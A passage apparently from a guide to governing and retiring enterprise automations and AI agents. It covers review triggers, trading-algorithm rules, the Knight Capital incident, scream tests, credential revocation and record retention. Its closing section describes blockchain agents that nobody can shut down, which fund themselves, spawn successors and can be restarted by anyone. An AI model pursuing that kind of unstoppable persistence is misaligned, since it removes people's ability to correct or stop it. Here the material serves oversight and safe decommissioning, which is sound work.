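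The company needs a threshold for cost and volume. It could call a review when either exceeds twice its average over the agent's last eight runs. This would catch a sudden jump from 25 quotes to 70, but not a gradual increase. If the number of quotes grew by 5% every week, each run would be only about 24% above the recent average, yet after a year the agent would be sending more than twelve times as many. The rule should also compare each run with the level at the last review.

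What the agent may do while it waits depends on the event. A new tool can stay blocked without harm, since the agent worked without it the week before. If the model is new, the renewal agent could spend one Monday writing drafts for somebody to compare with the previous quotes. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions hardly needs a review, but the person who made the change shouldn't be the only one to decide that it was trivial.

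### The rules for trading algorithms

Since January 2018, the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required financial firms that trade by algorithm to assess themselves every year and issue a validation report. The report covers the firm's algorithms, how it approves them and how it would keep the business running if they failed.

The rules separate the people who build algorithms from those who judge them. The firm's risk-management staff write the report with help from technical experts, internal auditors check it if the firm has them, and senior managers approve it. The firm must then correct any faults the report identifies. The yearly assessment also includes a test in which the firm runs its systems at twice the highest number of messages, and twice the highest trading volume, of the previous six months.

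The regulation also requires someone chosen by senior management to authorise every new algorithm and every substantial update before it goes live. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, added its own expectations in a 2018 statement, SS5/18, including an inventory of algorithms with named owners.

An accident at Citigroup's London trading business suggests that such rules don't guarantee that people look. In May 2022 a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked part of it, but a trading algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. UK regulators, who fined the firm about £62 million in 2024, found that the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without scrolling through its alerts. The Prudential Regulation Authority's findings covered weaknesses in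 trading controls from 2018 to 2022, when the yearly assessment was compulsory. The warning concerned a single order and was not a periodic review, but a sponsor can likewise click "renew" without reading what they are approving.

A company with 1,000 automations probably couldn't afford a validation report for each, but it could require an independent reviewer and a test for the dozen or so that move money or write to customers. For example, once a year, someone outside the sales department could run the renewal agent on copies of 20 old contracts, with its email switched off, and compare each quote with what the customer should have paid.

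## Shutting down an automation nobody owns

When a sponsor decides to end an automation, the owner normally does the work and knows what else might break. An orphan has no owner, so whoever takes on the shutdown has to work without that knowledge. The safest order leaves the steps that nobody can reverse until last:

1. Decide whether the danger calls for an immediate stop. If the automation is making wrong payments, or an intruder is using its credential, stop it and do everything else afterwards.
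2. Look for dependants, meaning the people and programs that use what it produces. They are easier to trace while it is still running.
3. Disable both its trigger and its access, in a way that someone can reverse within minutes.
4. Wait through at least one full cycle of use, so that anyone who needs the automation has a chance to miss it.
5. Revoke its credentials for good.
6. Settle the work it left unfinished. A payment due on Friday can't wait for this step, so someone should check for deadlines on the day of the stop.
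7. Archive the records that explain what it did.
8. Delete the rest.

If someone takes ownership of the automation during the wait, a handover replaces the shutdown. If an inactivity limit has already disabled the automation, the other steps are still needed.

### Knight Capital's unused code

In 2003 the American stockbroker Knight Capital stopped using a function called Power Peg, part of the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. Knight left the code on its servers, where other software could still start it. Two years later, Knight's programmers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and they didn't retest the function. If anything started Power Peg after that, it would keep sending orders without limit.

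This happened on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US market regulator's order against the firm, Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the on-off setting that once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth, and nobody checked. When customers' orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server, Power Peg started. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. (Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

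Knight didn't delete Power Peg, even though nobody had missed it in nine years and a wait of any length would have confirmed it was safe to delete. An organization should therefore remove disabled software from machines where live software can start it, and keep a copy in an archive from which only a person can restore it. It also shouldn't reuse the software's old settings, web addresses or account names.

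Knight's staff also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they searched for the cause while the orders kept going out. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

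People should be able to follow a stopping rule without understanding the automation. For example, the rule could let anyone on duty suspend an automation that is taking actions nobody present can explain or undo. Suspending its account or cutting its connection is safer than editing it, as Knight's attempted repair shows. Stopping the automation may not end the damage. Knight's loss came from the positions it was left with, about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

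### Switching it off to see who complains

Most orphaned automations are not urgent, and the usual way to find out whether anyone needs one is to switch it off and wait for complaints. IT staff call this a scream test. Microsoft used it on a large scale before moving its own servers to the cloud, when its list of servers was poor and it often didn't know who owned them. Asking owners hadn't worked well because they typically replied that they needed the server, and Microsoft attributed some of those answers to hoarding.

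Microsoft's *Managing resource efficiency in Azure and on-premises datacenters* (2015) describes a four-stage test, with each stage usually lasting a week. In the first stage, anyone who logged in to a little-used server saw a request to contact the IT department. In the second, the server restarted every four hours. In the third, Microsoft disabled all services on the server, and in the fourth it asked for permission to decommission the server. Staff could reverse any stage quickly. Microsoft put 15,000 servers through the process in seven months and got a response for 98% of them within 30 days. Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* reports that about 15% of machines were unused, whereas engineers had expected to find only a small number.

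A response rate of 98% still leaves about 300 servers that nobody responded about, and automations would probably get a lower rate. People see a notice when they log in to a server, but nobody logs in to a nightly job, so its notice has to go out with whatever the job produces. For the hospital's copy of appointment data, the IT department could put a warning on the reports for a week, then skip one night's copy, and stop the copy altogether a week later.

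Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix told IT Brew that before retiring an agent, he would audit its last 60 days, including how people start it and which other agents it deals with, and compare the results with what staff had assumed. He rejects switching the agent off just to see what happens. The audit is worth doing first because it is less disruptive than an outage. But an audit in October would miss the accountant's April tax job, and a log of what an agent did may not show who reads the results. An orphaned automation has no owner to fill in those gaps, so a test is usually necessary as well.

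How long to wait depends on how often people need the automation. v wiki, a practitioner's blog, recommends waiting for month-end if a system has anything to do with finance. Erich Kron of the security company KnowBe4 told IT Brew that he would wait a few months before deleting a suspect service account. Neither wait is long enough for the tax job. If someone disabled it in October and deleted it in January, the accountant would find out in April. When nobody knows how often an automation is needed, 13 months is safer, and keeping a disabled automation costs almost nothing.

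A long wait makes it more likely that the person who disabled the automation will be away, or will have left, when someone complains. sysdesign-wiki, an unsigned site about system design, recommends rehearsing the restoration so that whoever is on call at three in the morning can do it. It also reports that the online retailer Zalando changed its procedure for closing cloud accounts after an incident that Zalando analysed in January 2024. The company now simulates the deletion by blocking the account's network traffic before it deletes anything.

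Microsoft now calls its scream test crude. It has better records of who owns what, and every six months it asks who still uses each machine.

### Harm that nobody reports

A scream test works only if somebody notices the loss and connects it with the automation. In Help Net Security's example, staff delete the agent that kept a renewal system's customer records current. The renewal system gets no error because it can still read the records, which are now getting older. Its first quotes may be right if nothing about those customers has changed. A customer who later gets a wrong quote might pay it, or go to a competitor without complaining.

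Checking the database is a better way to find a dependant like this than waiting for complaints. An administrator can often list every account that reads the tables an agent writes to, and the renewal system would be on that list. During the wait, the company could also have the renewal system reject any record last updated more than a week ago, so that the fault produces an error message instead of going unnoticed.

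Shutting down an automation can harm people who don't know it exists. Suppose a clinic switches off a forgotten program that texts patients appointment reminders. No patient will complain about a text that didn't arrive, but more of them will miss their appointments. If the clinic has 400 appointments a week and patients usually miss 5%, that is 20 a week, give or take about four. A rise to 8%, or 32 a week, would stand out within the first week or so. A clinic with 40 appointments a week would have to count missed appointments for about ten weeks to see the same change.

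ClueBot NG, a program that undoes vandalism on the English-language Wikipedia, broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, treated these outages as natural experiments and found that the time it took to undo an edit almost doubled while the bot was down. A significantly smaller share of the edits made during the outages was undone at the time, though others eventually dealt with the vandalism that remained.

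Someone who ran this as a scream test might have concluded that Wikipedia could do without the bot, since the vandalism still got removed. Only a comparison with the weeks before the outage shows that readers saw vandalised pages for longer, and few of them could have known that a program was missing. ClueBot NG wasn't an orphan, and Wikipedia had volunteers and other tools that could take over its work, but many companies, like the one with the renewal agent, have nobody to do that. Before a shutdown, it therefore helps to record a few figures that the automation might affect, such as missed appointments or the share of contracts renewed, and check them again at the end of the wait.

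### Keys and unfinished work

Keys left behind by a deleted agent are hardest to clean up when other automations also use them. Help Net Security gives the example of a token that an agent shares with two other automations. Revoking the token would break those two, but leaving it active would let anyone who finds it use the retired agent's access. The solution is to give each of the other automations its own key, monitor the old token until nothing uses it, and then revoke it.

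*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an October 2025 paper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, argues that revoking an agent's current credentials isn't enough, because a system that still recognises the agent might issue it a new one. The paper calls for deleting the identity itself and passing the deletion on to every connected system. Companies already do something similar for employees with SCIM, a standard that lets a central directory tell other services to close a leaver's accounts. A proposed extension to SCIM would give agents their own entries, with owners and group memberships, so that one delete command could remove an agent everywhere.

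That extension was still experimental in late 2025, and it would reach only services connected to the directory, so it wouldn't remove a key that somebody had pasted into an outside tool. Some permissions are also set in the service the agent uses. For example, an agent with a Microsoft identity may have access to Google Cloud because an administrator configured Google to trust Microsoft's tokens. Will Pocknell of the technology company Insight warned IT Brew that this setting has to be removed too.

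The renewal agent uses the analyst's login, which she still needs in purchasing, so her account can't be deleted. Instead, someone has to remove the login stored in the agent's platform and take away her access to the customer database.

To check that a retired agent has stopped, Help Net Security suggests recording when staff disabled its identity and when anything last acted under it. If the last action came later, something is still running. This works well for an agent with its own identity, but if the agent used the analyst's login, her own work would also appear there every day. Someone would then have to look for things only the agent did, such as emails sent at seven o'clock on a Monday.

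An agent may also have scheduled a job for next week or handed half a task to another agent. Help Net Security advises sorting this work by whether anyone can undo it. Someone can discard a half-written draft in seconds, but disabling the agent won't recall a payment it has already sent for processing, and somebody may have to phone the bank. The search should include schedules the agent created for itself, since deleting the agent may not delete them.

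Anyone who restores an agent after a wait should check its queue first. If three weeks of quote requests have piled up, the agent might answer them all in one morning.

### What to keep, and for how long

Two of the specialists IT Brew interviewed disagree about what should remain after an agent is shut down. Pocknell describes cleaning up until it is almost as if the agent had never existed, while Bourgault would archive its prompts, reference articles and safety rules so that staff can bring it back quickly. An organisation can follow both by removing anything that gives access and archiving anything that explains the agent's behaviour. An old prompt in a read-only archive is little use to an intruder unless it contains a password.

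The archive matters most when the agent took part in decisions about people. If a lawyer questions a lending agent's refusal two years later, the lender needs the model, instructions and lending policy in force at the time, the applicant's data as the agent saw it, and the tools the agent called. A copy of the final settings shows only how the agent worked on its last day. Companies usually lose the rest because staff routinely overwrite prompts and systems delete old logs on a schedule meant for troubleshooting. One of the first steps in any shutdown is therefore to suspend automatic deletion of the agent's logs. Anything that expired earlier is gone, so an agent that makes decisions about people needs a dated history from its first day.

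The legal minimum retention periods can be too short. Once the EU's duties for high-risk AI apply, organisations that use such a system will have to keep its logs for at least six months, which would not be long enough to help the lender. Companies that supply the systems have to keep the technical documentation for ten years after putting them on the market. *Post-Decommission Monitoring Schedule*, an unsigned compliance template, sets out a routine for a ten-year period of this kind, with a yearly check that the archive still opens and a named person for each remaining duty. But if a system runs for eight of those ten years, the supplier only has to keep the documentation for two years after the system's last decision.

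It makes more sense to count the retention period from each decision and keep the record for as long as someone could challenge that decision. Under US credit rules, a lender generally has to keep a consumer's application records for 25 months, but an applicant who alleges discrimination has five years to sue. A lender that deletes the records in month 26 has followed the retention rule but may have no evidence to defend itself with.

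| What the agent leaves | What to do with it | When it can go |
|---|---|---|
| Data, model, instructions and tools behind each decision | Archive, read-only | When nobody can challenge the decision any more |
| Final instructions and settings | Move off live machines | At the end of the wait, unless they explain a decision |
| Notes and cached customer data | Keep only what explains a decision | The rest at the end of the wait, or sooner if the law requires it |
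| Keys, tokens and trust settings | Disable at the stop | At the end of the wait |
| Record of the shutdown | Keep with the archive | When the last decision record goes |

Notes and cached data need the most care because they can contain personal details. If a customer has a legal right to have data erased, the company can't wait 13 months to erase it. It can erase the customer's details from the disabled agent's memory and leave the rest in place.

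The shutdown record should state who made the decision, when and why, and where the archive is. For an orphan, it should also list where staff looked for an owner, so that a colleague who later asks about the missing reports doesn't have to search again.

### Agents that nobody can stop

All of this assumes that somebody can switch the automation off. The recruiter's employer can't stop her agent, but she can, and so can the company that runs it. Nobody may be able to stop some agents on a blockchain, a database that thousands of independent computers maintain together. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* is a work of design fiction that invents a standard for passing agents on to heirs, but it builds on existing technology.

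Blockchain programs can be written so that even their developers can't remove them. When an attacker drained an investment fund called The DAO in 2016, reversing the theft required a disputed change to the whole Ethereum network. An agent can also run inside a sealed part of a computer chip and generate its own keys there, which its creator never sees. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents that have their own wallets, issue tokens to pay for their computing, and create successors.

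Zittrain saw regular payments as a check on forgotten agents because they keep somebody in touch with the service. An agent that earns its own money doesn't have that check. It stops if its money runs out, but anyone can restart it years later by sending it funds. A bankrupt agent is therefore much like Power Peg between 2003 and 2012, inactive but still able to run.

In the paper's fictional scenario, a registry confirms an owner's death and the agent passes to an heir. The paper then describes flaws in this scheme. Thieves could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, or suppress the news of a real death and keep the agent's income. Worst of all, automatically transferring a valuable agent when its owner dies gives somebody a reason to kill the owner.

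The paper also describes a cruder form of control that needs no registry. If nobody can stop the agent, businesses can refuse to deal with it. Trading sites can delist its tokens, and companies that issue dollar-linked tokens can freeze its balance, as some already do with addresses linked to crime. These measures restrict the agent but don't shut it down, and they work only if somebody notices it and identifies its address.

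The better time to act is before launch, when a creator could write the program so that it stops trading unless a person signs a renewal every 90 days. The agent can't remove this expiry date. A creator who wants the agent to be unstoppable won't do this, and no rule on an open network can force them to. The paper gives no example of an agent that has outlived its owner in this way, and it leaves open what should happen to one that every heir refuses.
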